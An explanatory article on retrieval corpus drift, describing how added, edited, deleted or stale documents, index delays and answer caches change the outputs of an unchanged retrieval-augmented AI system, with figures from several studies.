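# Retrieval corpus drift: how changing documents alter the answers of an unchanged AI system

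## How a grounded AI system uses documents, and what can change around a fixed model

Retrieval corpus drift is change over time in the documents an AI system can look up, while its model and prompt stay the same. This can change the system's answers. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning (2026) asked a system about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer. When the system could search only one of the seven parts of a web archive, it twice named the *Devastator*. With access to all seven parts, it twice named a different ship, the *Executor*.

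Ning changed only the corpus (all the documents a system could retrieve at a given time), enlarging it all at once. The requested model, the prompt, the search method, the number of documents given to the model and the generation settings stayed the same. In ordinary use, people add, revise and withdraw documents gradually, but the documents affect answers through the same process.

A grounded AI system retrieves documents for a question and writes its answer with them in view. Companies run such systems over their own manuals and policies. AI search services, such as ChatGPT search or Google's AI Overviews (generated summaries on the results page), use web pages. These summaries have become common. In September 2026 the search-data firm Ahrefs found one on 78.3% of US desktop results for keywords without a brand name and on 73.3% for keywords with one, according to Search Engine Journal's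 *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Over 80% Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews* also gives a lower estimate, a little over 62%, from another firm, seoClarity. Trackers disagree about the level, but the upward trend is clearer. GoogleWatchBlog's *Googles AI-Overview wird zum Default* (2026) reports that in Germany the share of about 100 million tracked keywords with a summary rose from about 30% in July to 57.9% on 6 November. Neither the Ahrefs nor the German figures are shares of real searches, because they count collected results pages and keywords, and people type some keywords far more often than others.

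### From document to answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual design of a grounded system, a retriever selects passages and a language model answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design under that name. In its simple version, a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia was split into about 21 million passages of 100 words, which were used to build an index, the searchable copy of the corpus. Indexes have grown since, and one entry to a 2026 evaluation of RAG systems, *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), used one with about 922 million passages. A RAG system searches the index rather than the documents themselves, so an edit to a document has no effect on the answers until someone updates the index.

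Two common ways to find passages for a question are keyword retrieval and embedding retrieval. Keyword retrieval looks for passages that contain the question's words. Its standard scoring rule, BM25, takes into account how often a word occurs in the passage, how rare the word is in the corpus and how long the passage is (*RAGSmith*, 2025). Embedding retrieval compares the approximate meaning of texts. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The operator computes the lists for all passages in advance. When a question arrives, the system computes a list for it, and the retriever returns the passages whose lists are closest.

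Keyword search and embeddings fail in different cases. *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026) gives the example that a keyword search for "beam-induced background" can miss a passage about "backgrounds from muon decays", which means the same thing. Embeddings handle such paraphrases better but do worse with rare acronyms and newly coined terms. *DeclineCraft* (2026) notes that they can also fail to distinguish exact names, such as those of catalogue items, which keyword search matches.

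Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the lists. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the original scores and uses only the ranks. It gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) for each list where it appears, then sorts the passages by their totals. A passage that ranks third on both lists gets 2/63, about 0.032, which places it above a passage that ranks first on one list and is missing from the other, with 1/61, about 0.016. Some systems then use a separate model, called a ranker, to put the candidates in a final order.

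The system places only the k highest-ranked passages, the top-k, in the model's prompt. These passages are the evidence for the question. A passage ranked k + 1 has no influence on the answer, however good it is. In Ning's experiment, k was eight and the system cut each document to at most 1,200 characters, so the prompt contained at most 9,600 characters of document text.

The model then writes the answer, which the evidence influences but does not fully determine. Ning prompted the model to answer concisely from its own knowledge and any evidence supplied, warned it that the evidence might be incomplete, irrelevant or untrusted, and allowed it to reply "UNKNOWN". A model's own knowledge can be enough. When no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly on one test set, whereas a system that could only copy from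 its passages would have scored zero.

An AI search service usually cites the pages it used, with links. A reader who follows a link sees the current page, but the model may have worked from an older copy in the index.

### The model's part and the corpus's part

A short formula separates what the model contributes from what the documents contribute. Write *E* for a possible set of evidence passages and *t* for the date. Then

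$$P_t(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{E} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, E) \times P_t(E \mid \text{question})$$

The probability that the system gives a particular answer on a given date is a sum over every set of passages it might retrieve. Each term is the probability that the model gives that answer when it has those passages, multiplied by the probability that the system retrieves them on that date. The model, the prompt and the generation settings fix the first factor, so it has no *t*. The second factor depends on the corpus and the index at time *t*. If the model and the retrieval method stay the same, the date can affect the answer only through the second factor.

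The formula is based on one in Lewis and colleagues' paper that sums over single documents and weights each by its retrieval probability. The version with sets fits systems that, like Ning's, put all the retrieved passages into one prompt.

Suppose an employee asks how many days of leave carry over to the next year. When the index holds only the old policy, the model sees that version and answers "five" 95% of the time. When the new policy has fully replaced it, the model answers "five" 2% of the time. If both versions stay in the index, and retrieval returns the old one in four runs out of ten and the new one in the other six, the same model answers "five" with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 0.39.

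In practice the sum often has a single term, because the same question to the same snapshot (the corpus and index as they stood at one moment) retrieves the same passages. Ning checked this by running every retrieval twice, and all 1,800 pairs matched in their documents, order and text. Other designs can be less repeatable. In one variant that *DeclineCraft* tests, a language model first rewrites the question into three short search queries, and the system merges their results. The benchmark stores the rewrites so that every model under test gets the same ones, but a live system that writes fresh queries each time could retrieve different evidence from an unchanged index.

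The main attraction of RAG is that the documents can change while the model stays the same. Lewis and colleagues showed that they could update the system's knowledge by replacing the index, and *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) lists this as a benefit because the model does not have to be retrained. The same property makes corpus drift possible, in which changes to the documents alter answers without anyone intending it. Drift can also improve answers. In Ning's experiment, the system twice replied "UNKNOWN" when asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, but twice gave the correct name, Polly Walker, when the corpus was expanded to seven parts. Most answers in the experiment kept the same meaning after the corpus grew.

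### Who changes the corpus

Six kinds of change can move the second factor while the retrieval method stays the same, and different people make them.

| Change | What happens | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | A new document enters the corpus and competes for a place in the top-k | Authors and publishers; an operator who connects a new source |
| Edit | The text changes under the same address or file name | The document's owner |
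| Deletion | The document disappears | The document's owner, or an administrator who clears out old files |
| Relocation | The document moves, and the old address leads nowhere or to something else | Whoever runs the website or the document store |
| Loss of access | The document still exists, but the system can no longer read or use it | A publisher who blocks the system or puts up a paywall; an administrator who changes permissions |
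| Delayed refresh | The document has changed, but the index still holds the old copy | The operator of the index |

Delayed refresh makes a changed answer harder to trace, because the answer changes later than the document does. If a publisher corrects a page in March and the index picks up the correction in May, the answer changes on a day when nobody edited the page.

An AI system can lose access to a document even when the document's text has not changed. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by the UK's competition regulator, requires Google to let publishers withhold their content, including single pages, from use as evidence in its AI answers. Google may not penalise withheld pages in its ordinary search results. The duty to offer these controls takes effect on 3 December 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). A page can then keep its wording and its place in the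 ordinary results but drop out of the corpus that Google's AI features use to answer questions.

### Four things that look like corpus drift

A changed answer is weak evidence of corpus drift, because several other things can also change an answer. The most common is chance. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt with the same evidence can give different answers. Ning tested this on 400 questions from the Natural Questions test set. Two answers to the same question from the same snapshot differed in wording about 75% of the time, even after a standard clean-up of the text, and a judge model classified them as different in factual content 10.9% of the time. These rates are for one model at its provider's default settings, and other systems would have different rates. Still, anyone who asks the same question in spring and again in autumn is likely to get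 a different text even if no document has changed.

A silent update changes the first factor, the model. Companies that rent a model over the internet request it by name, and the provider can change what runs under that name. Ning could therefore hold the *requested* model constant, but could not guarantee that the same model ran throughout. The experiment also mixed the order of the corpus conditions so that a change in the service partway through would not affect only one of them. Users of a search product know even less about which model they are using, since they do not choose it. Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) notes that Gemini 4 Argon, a new Google model, now runs part of AI Mode, Google's conversational search. AI Mode's answers may differ before and after that switch even if the web pages have not changed.

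Users also change what they ask. Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that people were asking longer questions and that AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional searches. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) cites data from the analytics firm Similarweb showing that prompts per AI Mode session more than doubled between January and October. An operator who watches only the average answer in the logs could mistake the effect of such a shift for the effect of changed documents. Asking the system the same fixed list of questions at intervals removes this cause.

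A change of retriever, embedding model or ranking rule is the hardest to tell apart from corpus drift, because it acts on the same factor of the formula. Different passages can reach the top-k even though the documents are the same. For example, an operator can change the evidence for a question by swapping one embedding model for another. *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of public-health questions, compared eight such models for one retrieval pipeline. A company that runs its own index can at least record these swaps and change one thing at a time.

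In a web search service, the provider makes these changes, and outsiders mostly have to guess at them. On 24 October 2026, several independent tracking tools showed unusual movement in Google's rankings while website owners were discussing shifts in their traffic. Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) inferred from both that Google had probably adjusted its ranking. Google had confirmed a spam update that finished earlier that month, but this adjustment was one of several it had not confirmed.

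Sometimes a change is abrupt enough to date. The marketing agency Salience, using Similarweb's data on US desktop users, reports that ChatGPT began sending a larger share of its visits to homepages after OpenAI released a search update on 7 May 2026. The share had been between 24% and 26% for nine weeks. It was 48% in the week of the update and about 60% by late May. Publishers across the web are unlikely to have all reworked their pages in the same week, so a change on OpenAI's side is a much more likely cause. But the data record where people clicked, which depends on how ChatGPT displays its links as well as on what it retrieves, so we can't tell from them whether the cause was a new ranking rule, a new model or a new page layout.

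## How company document stores change and go out of date

A company's document store goes out of date mostly through ordinary office work. Suppose the new leave policy in the earlier example lets employees carry over ten days instead of five. If the new file has a new name, the indexer (the program that copies documents into the index) adds it and keeps the old entry. Both versions can now appear in the top-k results. HR may then delete the old file from its own folder, but the index still has separate entries for a copy a manager saved in the onboarding pack two years ago and a wiki page where someone pasted the old carry-over rule. Version history can add more copies. *ContextNest* (2026) notes that a system that indexes a whole storage layer, including its history, may return superseded versions alongside current ones.

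Even when a company deliberately deletes a file, the file's entry can stay in the search index. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* says that the indexer in Azure AI Search, a commercial search service, detects changed files by default but not deleted ones. Microsoft's *Manage a data deletion detection policy* gives a similar warning for records in one of its databases. The remedy is a "soft delete", in which the company marks the file as deleted, waits for the indexer to remove the matching entry, and only then erases the file. The company has to set this up before the indexer's first run. If it adds the deletion policy later, files deleted before then stay in the index even after the company resets the indexer, and Microsoft suggests building a new index.

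Users have reported this problem on Microsoft's help forum. In *Does deletion of a document in blob will delete the documents data*, lakshmi (2024) described deleting a file, resetting the indexer and running it again, but still getting answers from the deleted file. Another post, *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*, describes a setup in which one index fed another. The deleted file disappeared from the first index but stayed in the second, which held the final passages. Two forum posts can't show how common the fault is, but they match the behaviour in Microsoft's documentation.

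Permissions change too. If an administrator removes the indexer's access to a folder, the index may keep copies that no longer update or drop the documents, depending on how the company configured it. If the index keeps its own copy of the access lists, an employee who loses access to a file may still get answers from it until the next refresh. An employee who changes department may also get a different answer to the same question, because the system can now search a different set of files for them.

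In a blog post on what it calls vector drift, Microsoft describes operators who switch to a new embedding model for questions but keep the old model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each text, for documents. The two sets of embeddings are not comparable, so the rankings become misleading. Microsoft also recommends periodically recomputing the embeddings of stable documents, but this helps only if the model, the text or the way of cutting it into passages has changed. Otherwise, the model gives the same text essentially the same embeddings.

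### A year of change in ten code repositories

In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a collection of ten public code repositories changed in a year. The repositories are related to LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. Developers constantly move, rewrite and delete material in them, so they have problems similar to those of a company's private files.

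The team used the October 2024 and October 2025 versions of each repository. They split the files into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) and treated each piece as a document. They used 203 questions that programmers had asked about LangChain on Stack Overflow. An earlier project had used GPT-4o to break the answers into 640 key facts, and the team reused these facts for both years.

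They then used four retrievers to search each snapshot for documents that supported each fact. The queries were the known answer, the key facts and some model-written text. They used Command A, a language model from Cohere, to judge which results supported which facts.

| Repository | Documents, 2024 | Documents, 2025 | Share of supporting documents, 2024 | Share of supporting documents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
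| LangChain | 11,037 | 3,628 | 50.9% | 24.8% |
| LangChain (JavaScript version) | 3,852 | 3,921 | 18.6% | 25.5% |
| LlamaIndex | 11,627 | 9,751 | 16.1% | 22.6% |
| Transformers | 13,580 | 13,798 | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| OpenAI Cookbook | 537 | 970 | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| Chroma | 1,359 | 2,949 | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| Four others | 1,566 | 4,148 | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| All ten | 43,558 | 39,165 | 100% | 100% |

The main LangChain repository lost two-thirds of its documents, and its share of the supporting documents halved. The 2025 collection still supported 639 of the 640 facts, and therefore all but one of the 203 questions. Kuissi and colleagues attribute this to relevant material having "migrated" to other repositories, such as LlamaIndex, a competing toolkit, but the counts alone can't show that the same text moved. The researchers also suspect that competing projects expanded their own documentation to cover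 similar tasks, which would produce the same pattern.

The team also tested 14 retrievers on both snapshots to see whether those that did well in 2024 still did well in 2025. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed. Fourteen retrievers make 91 pairs, so if *d* pairs swap places and there are no ties, τ = 1 − 2*d*/91. The last column below uses this formula to convert each correlation into the number of pairs that swapped.

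| Measure | What it measures | Retrievers whose score rose / fell | τ | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@50 | Share of supporting documents found in the first 50 results | 7 / 6 (one unchanged) | 0.978 | 1 |
| α-nDCG@10 | Whether the first ten results rank supporting documents high and cover different facts | 2 / 12 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Coverage@20 | Share of key facts that the first 20 results support | 6 / 8 | 0.692 | 14 |

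Most scores changed little. The keyword method BM25 fell by the largest proportion on all three measures, with its coverage dropping from 0.576 to 0.489. This is plausibly because another project's documentation uses different names for the same function, though the study did not test this.

Kuissi and colleagues conclude that such a benchmark can remain reliable for comparing retrievers if someone judges the documents again for each snapshot. The rank correlations support that conclusion, but they don't show that a company's answers would still be correct after a similar reorganisation.

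One reason is that the study pooled ten repositories. A company that had indexed only LangChain's documentation would have had no LlamaIndex pages to retrieve instead. The paper gives the example of "agents", which LangChain's developers moved to a separate project, so questions about them would fail against the 2025 LangChain repository.

The test for support was also generous. A fact counted as supported if the judge model accepted any one document from a large pool, so a single lenient judgement was enough. The team built the pool partly by searching with the known answer, so the result shows that a supporting document existed, but not that searching with an ordinary question would find it. Even the best retriever's first 20 results covered only about 87% of the key facts in 2025.

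The main limitation is that the facts came from the old answers. If a 2025 document supports a 2024 answer, the answer may still be right, or both may be outdated. For one question, about an import error with a LangChain component that loads PDF files, 91.7% of the supporting documents came from LangChain in 2024. In 2025 the largest share, 34.6%, came from LlamaIndex. A document about LlamaIndex can support a general statement about loading files without including the import that works in the current version of LangChain. The paper acknowledges part of this problem, noting that collections such as Wikipedia, where the answers themselves change, may need new facts extracted for each snapshot.

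### Why similarity search does not prefer the current version

The redundancy that kept those questions supported also keeps withdrawn statements in the document store, and ranking by similarity does little to favour the current version. A question such as "How many days of leave carry over?" names the subject but not the answer. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions match the question almost equally well.

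*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this with real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. The store held every version as a separate one-sentence statement, and the questions asked for the current value. On 468 test facts, embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of questions, and BM25 for 59.2%. Embedding search returned the current version among the first five results for 98.5% of questions, but nearly always alongside an outdated one. The benchmark models an AI agent's memory rather than a folder of policies. Longer documents would give a retriever more text to tell versions apart, though two versions of a policy often differ by only a few words.

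Longer texts show a similar pattern. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find sentences whose facts had changed, then used a language model to write questions with a current and an outdated answer. They also built a search engine over the old and new versions of the articles. When it gave no preference to recent text, its first five results included an outdated document for 88.4% of questions and a current one for 87.1%. Scoring newer documents higher reduced the outdated figure to 49.5%, but also reduced the current figure to 70.2%. This is probably because age is a poor guide to whether a document is still valid, since a ten-year-old page may still be correct and a rule from last month may already have been replaced.

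Sometimes the newer document does not look relevant. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in a software library is "still unpatched". The original warning closely matches the question. The release note announcing the fix refers to a new version number instead, and it ranked 420th out of 2,300 documents. A company equivalent would be a short email ending a benefit that a policy describes in detail.

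Bacellar tested embedding search on security notices, US Supreme Court decisions and drug records. A question counted as a success only if the answer was correct and every overridden document in the top five results came with one that overrode it. Embedding search succeeded on 27.0% of questions about security notices, 17.2% about court decisions and 6.4% about drug records. A two-stage method that first finds a relevant document and then looks for whatever overrides it reached 97.5%, 92.6% and 77.4%. These collections have formal links between old and new documents, such as a shared identifier for a security flaw. Most companies don't label emails that precisely, so the method would probably work less well on their documents.

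### What the model does with old and new versions

When both versions reach the top-k, the model has to choose between them or report the conflict. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 questions. They gave the models the current date and each passage's last modification date, and told them to prefer the most current information. The table compares two sets of three passages. The first set contains the correct passage and two irrelevant but similar-looking ones. In the second, an outdated passage replaces one of the irrelevant ones.

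| Model | Correct, without outdated passage | Correct, with outdated passage | Wrong or misleading, without | Wrong or misleading, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

The remaining answers expressed uncertainty. A single outdated passage therefore roughly tripled the largest model's wrong answers and harmed the smaller models more. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the conflict better. The paper also warns that its outdated passages closely resemble the current ones, because they come from earlier versions of the same articles, whereas outdated text on the web is more varied. This difference matters less for a company store, where an old policy usually resembles its replacement.

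The order of the passages had a large effect, which differed between models. With the same three kinds of passage, Llama 70B answered 88.4% correctly when the newest came first and 73.5% when it came last, while Qwen 7B answered 41.4% and 63.9% correctly. Murshed found something similar with a larger model from the Qwen 2.5 family. Moving newer statements towards the front lowered its accuracy by 22.9 points, but when Murshed reversed the order of the whole prompt, the same step raised accuracy by 13.9 points. An operator who sorts passages by date without testing the model could make the answers worse.

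To isolate the effect of leftover versions, Murshed compared two stores whose search returned the same statement first for every question. One store also returned older versions further down, while the other had removed them. Qwen 2.5 14B answered 32.7% of questions correctly with the older versions present and 98.3% without them. GLM-4.6 answered 68.4% correctly with them and 97.9% without. A company that checks only whether the top result is current would have missed this difference. Showing the year beside each statement nearly eliminated the difference for both models.

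Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had been reversed. In one test, they showed models only the old guidance for 50 of these cases and changed the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The models barely adjusted their answers. But when the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

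The two findings are compatible. Murshed's models saw both versions and only needed to pick the later year. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, the replacement was missing, and the date on an old document doesn't show that someone has since withdrawn it. Ouyang and colleagues' models saw both versions with dates and still made mistakes, so Murshed's short, uniform statements probably made the choice easier than it would be with real documents.

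An outdated document can make a model wrong on a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed and colleagues counted only questions that a model answered correctly without any document. One outdated document made a Llama model wrong on 30% of them and a Qwen model on 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much newer model, dropped 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Companies have a good reason to tell a model to follow the document, since they want answers from their own files. With a private leave policy, the model usually has no knowledge of its own to check an old file against.

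Systems that track versions do better than ordinary RAG, though most of the evidence comes from their developers. Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, wrote 100 questions about 34 software documents. Ordinary RAG correctly answered 55% of the 20 questions about a particular version, while their system, which filters by version, correctly answered all 20. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, reports that ordinary RAG gave the superseded value 15–40% of the time when it had to answer, but Yadav's company sells a competing product.

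Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, used a more realistic store of about 73,000 official Chinese documents from a working deployment. Their commercial system, which filters out superseded documents before the model answers, scored 97.7 on 200 questions. A hosted service scored 88.1 when they simply uploaded the files to it. The two systems also used different retrievers and models, so we don't know how much of the gap came from handling versions. The hosted service's score suggests that uploading everything works for many questions.

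In the controlled experiments, researchers added the outdated text on purpose, so their error rates apply to questions where an outdated version exists. To estimate how often employees get an outdated answer, a company would also need to know how many of its documents have been superseded and how often people ask about them. It could measure this by sampling questions from its logs and checking the retrieved passages for outdated text.

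### Pages that AI writes or rewrites

AI writing tools can also copy old rules into new documents. If an employee asks an assistant to draft an FAQ page while the old leave policy is still in the index, the draft may state the five-day rule. Once the employee publishes the page, the store holds an old rule in a document with today's date. Deleting the original policy does not remove the rule from the new page, and a ranker that favours recent documents will tend to rank that page higher. Ahmed and colleagues found the general problem when they tested a ranker that used document dates. It reduced the harm from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could lead it to favour the outdated text.

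A company could instead let a model maintain the store, rewriting or deleting old entries as new information arrives. Murshed tested a published method of this kind, ERASE, on 150 changing facts. For each new statement, the system retrieved the five most similar stored entries and asked a model whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, a second model answered 98.0% of questions correctly from the resulting store. With the smaller Qwen 2.5 14B, accuracy was 86.7%, and the search returned neither the old nor the new version of 13.3% of the facts. The smaller model had deleted entries about people and organisations that the new statement did not mention.

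A stronger model did not always maintain the store better. In LangMem, another memory system Murshed tested, GLM-4.6 tended to merge old and new values into short histories. The answering model then got 61.3% of questions right, compared with 83.3% when Qwen 2.5 14B maintained the store. A policy's history may be useful to an auditor, but it also gives the answering model the old rule whenever someone asks for the current one.

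## How web pages, and access to them, change

An AI search service uses pages that other people own and edit. A publisher who corrects a page can ask search engines to recrawl it, but can't control when an AI search service updates its copies. The delay can be minutes or weeks, and it adds up over several steps.

### From an edited page to a changed answer

Suppose a museum raises its ticket price from €12 to €15 and updates its web page. An AI search service that relies on an index will keep answering "€12" until the index includes the new version. First a crawler, a program that downloads pages for the index, has to revisit the page, and then the search company has to process the new copy and add it to the index. No crawler can check every page all the time, so search companies typically revisit busy news sites often and quiet pages rarely.

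Some services download the live page when a user asks a question. The model then reads the new price straight away, and the index affects only whether the service finds the museum's page.

Caches can add further delay. A cache is a store of earlier results that a service reuses, because searching, downloading pages and running a model for every question is slow and expensive. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, describe a cache that stores results at three points, with different effects on whether the user gets the museum's new price. If the service reuses the text of a page, the model gets the old price even after a new search. If it reuses the list of addresses from an earlier search but downloads the pages again, the model gets the new price but misses any page published since that search, such as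 a news story about free entry on Sundays. If it reuses a finished answer, the user gets "€12" until that answer expires.

These delays add up. Suppose the crawler visits once a week, the search company updates the index once a day, and the service reuses answers for up to 24 hours. In the worst case, the museum edits its page just after a visit, the crawler copies the new page just after an index update, and the service stores an answer with the old €12 price just before the next update. The new price takes 7 + 1 + 1 = 9 days to reach users. If the timing is random and people ask the question often, the average delay is about four and a half days.

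A service can also miss an edit, or keep a mistake after the publisher has corrected it. If the museum posts a wrong price on Tuesday morning and fixes it on Wednesday, a crawler that visits every Monday never copies the mistake. One that visits every Tuesday evening does, and the wrong price stays in the index for most of a week after the correction.

A service could in principle avoid some of this delay by checking whether a page has changed since the last download. If it hasn't, the website's server can return "not modified" instead of the whole page. Mansoor and colleagues tried this with 53 servers that supplied the information needed for the check. Only six (11.3%) returned "not modified", and the rest sent the full page anyway. The check also took 565 milliseconds on average, about half as long as a full download. Because checking saves so little, a service has a reason to rely on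 estimates of how quickly pages change.

### How often pages change

Mansoor and colleagues built FreshCache-Bench, a set of 8,072 questions in five classes, from historical facts to live traffic. They searched the web for each question, downloaded the top results, and downloaded the same pages again after about 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days. Each time, they removed menus and similar material and converted the main text to a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes.

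They then fitted a half-life for each class, which is the time it takes for half the pages to change. If *h* is the half-life, the share of pages that have changed after time *t* is

$$1 - 2^{-t/h}$$

For questions about finance and news, the fitted half-life is 15 hours. A day is 24/15 = 1.6 half-lives, so the model predicts that 2^(−1.6), or about 33%, of the pages will be unchanged after a day and 67% will have changed. The fourth column below repeats this calculation for the other classes. The last column gives the share of changes seen after 24 hours that a judge model classified as making an earlier answer wrong.

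| Class | Typical subject | Half-life | Predicted share of pages changed after a day | Changes that would make an old answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless | History, definitions | 22 days | 3% | 4.5% (1 of 22) |
| Slow | Company and policy facts | 16 days | 4% | 20.8% (11 of 53) |
| Medium | Finance, news | 15 hours | 67% | 20.2% (21 of 104) |
| Fast | Live scores, prices | 3 hours | Over 99% | 33.3% (42 of 126) |
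| Real-time | Traffic, weather | 30 seconds (assumed) | Practically all | 67.0% (61 of 91) |

Across all classes, the judge, a small language model called Llama 3.2 3B, rated only 34.3% of the 396 changes as relevant to the answer. The others included rotating banners and view counters, which alter the hash but not the facts. Because the model is small, its individual judgments are not very reliable, but a second test gave a similar result. Mansoor and colleagues generated answers to 250 questions from the original pages and again from the same pages a day later. Only 17.2% of the detected changes led to an error in the answer.

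A page can also become outdated without changing. For example, a page that names last year's champion has the same hash after this year's final. Comparing page hashes therefore misses this source of outdated answers, and it overstates how many outdated answers come from page edits.

The half-lives are rough because each one averages over pages that change at very different rates. After the team filtered out websites whose pages changed for spurious reasons, 477 pages had changed after one hour, 699 after 24 hours and 1,195 after seven days. The first count is 40% of the last, although a week is 168 times as long as an hour. Some pages must change almost continuously while many others rarely change, and Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single rate cannot capture both patterns.

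The shortest fitted half-life also looks too short, because it implies that nearly every page for a fast question changes within a day. The benchmark has 2,000 fast questions, and the team downloaded at least one page for 86% of them, yet only 699 pages across all five classes had changed after 24 hours. The gap would be smaller if many questions shared the same pages. Still, the order of the classes is more believable than the exact number of hours.

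Blocked pages make the estimates even less certain. Many of the fastest-changing pages, such as live scoreboards, blocked the team's automated downloads, so the team could not record their changes. This made the fast class look slower than the medium one in an earlier version of the estimates. The seven-day download corrected that error, but the problem remained for real-time questions, so the 30-second figure is an assumption rather than a measurement.

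### How long a service can reuse an answer

FreshCache uses the half-lives to decide when a stored result is too old. In its simpler version, it reuses a finished answer only if the estimated chance that the answer is out of date is at most 10%. Mansoor and colleagues assume that answers go out of date somewhat faster than single pages, and raise the probability that a page is unchanged to the power 1.5 to allow for this. The longest permitted age *t* then satisfies

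$$2^{-1.5t/h} = 0.9$$

which gives *t* ≈ 0.10*h*. A service following this rule could reuse an answer for about 2.2 days if the question is timeless, 1.5 hours if it is about finance or news, and 18 minutes if it is about a live score. It never reuses answers to real-time questions. Two people who ask about a historical date a day apart can therefore get an identical answer because the service never searched again.

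The team simulated several caches on the benchmark's questions and their paraphrases, with stored results that were 24 hours old. When a cache matched similar questions and gave each class a fixed expiry time, 14.9% of reused results relied on a page that had since changed. The simpler version of FreshCache reduced this to 3.3%. A version that also learned from features of the question and the website reduced it to 0.1% and still avoided 97% of searches.

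That last figure is unlikely to hold in other settings. The simulation checked only whether the stored pages had changed, so it missed new pages that a fresh search would have found. The learned version also did much worse on two outside sets of questions with known answer changes. On one set, based on Wikipedia, it reused answers for 15.6% of questions, and 29.2% of the reused answers were wrong where a fresh search would have been right. On the other set, about daily events, it classified almost every stored answer as too risky to reuse. The simpler version reused answers for about a quarter of the questions about daily events, and 16.3% of those answers were wrong in the same way. Commercial services rarely disclose their expiry rules, so outsiders have to infer the delay from when answers change.

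### How soon new pages appear and deleted ones go

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured both delays on ten AI search services. They published 27 test articles on public websites, covering an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion. They asked every service the same questions each day for 15 days, and deleted all the articles after the measurements on Day 11.

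Eight of the ten services cited an article about the invented concept within a week. The table gives the approximate day of the first citation, inferred from the study's counts of responses from that citation onward and its rate of five questions a day. Some days could be off by one because a few responses are missing.

| Service | First citation of an article about the invented concept |
|---|---|
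| Doubao (ByteDance), Google AI, Grok, Perplexity | Day 1 |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | Day 3 |
| ChatGPT, Kimi (Moonshot AI) | Day 4 |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Day 7 |
| DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba) | Not in the first week |

Qwen never cited an article on the invented concept during the 15 days, but it cited articles on the other two topics on Day 1, so a slow crawler alone can't explain the omission. A service may find a page quickly and still not select it for a particular question. In a separate trial, Doubao cited a new page one hour after a set of 13 pages had gone online, so crawling and indexing that page took roughly an hour at most.

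An invented concept has no other pages that compete for a place in the top-k. A correction to a well-known fact would compete with many pages that state the old version, so these delays are closer to a best case. They also apply only to the websites where the team published, and crawlers may visit other sites less often.

Deleting the articles reduced the citations but didn't end them. Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the invented concept on Days 12 to 15, and several other services occasionally did too. Mainly Qwen cited the invented product before the deletion, and mainly Yuanbao and Doubao did afterwards. Citations of the opinion articles had stopped by Day 12. Liu and colleagues suggest cached pages, delayed index updates or other outdated retrieval data as explanations, but they could see only the services' answers and citations, not their internal systems.

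Doubao was among the fastest services to cite a new page and the most persistent in citing deleted ones. A service can be both because a crawler can find a new page through a link on a site it visits often, but it usually detects a deletion only when it tries to download that page again. The test ended four days after the deletion, so it doesn't show how much longer the citations lasted. Cited sources also change from week to week for other reasons, so some of the decline might have happened without the deletion.

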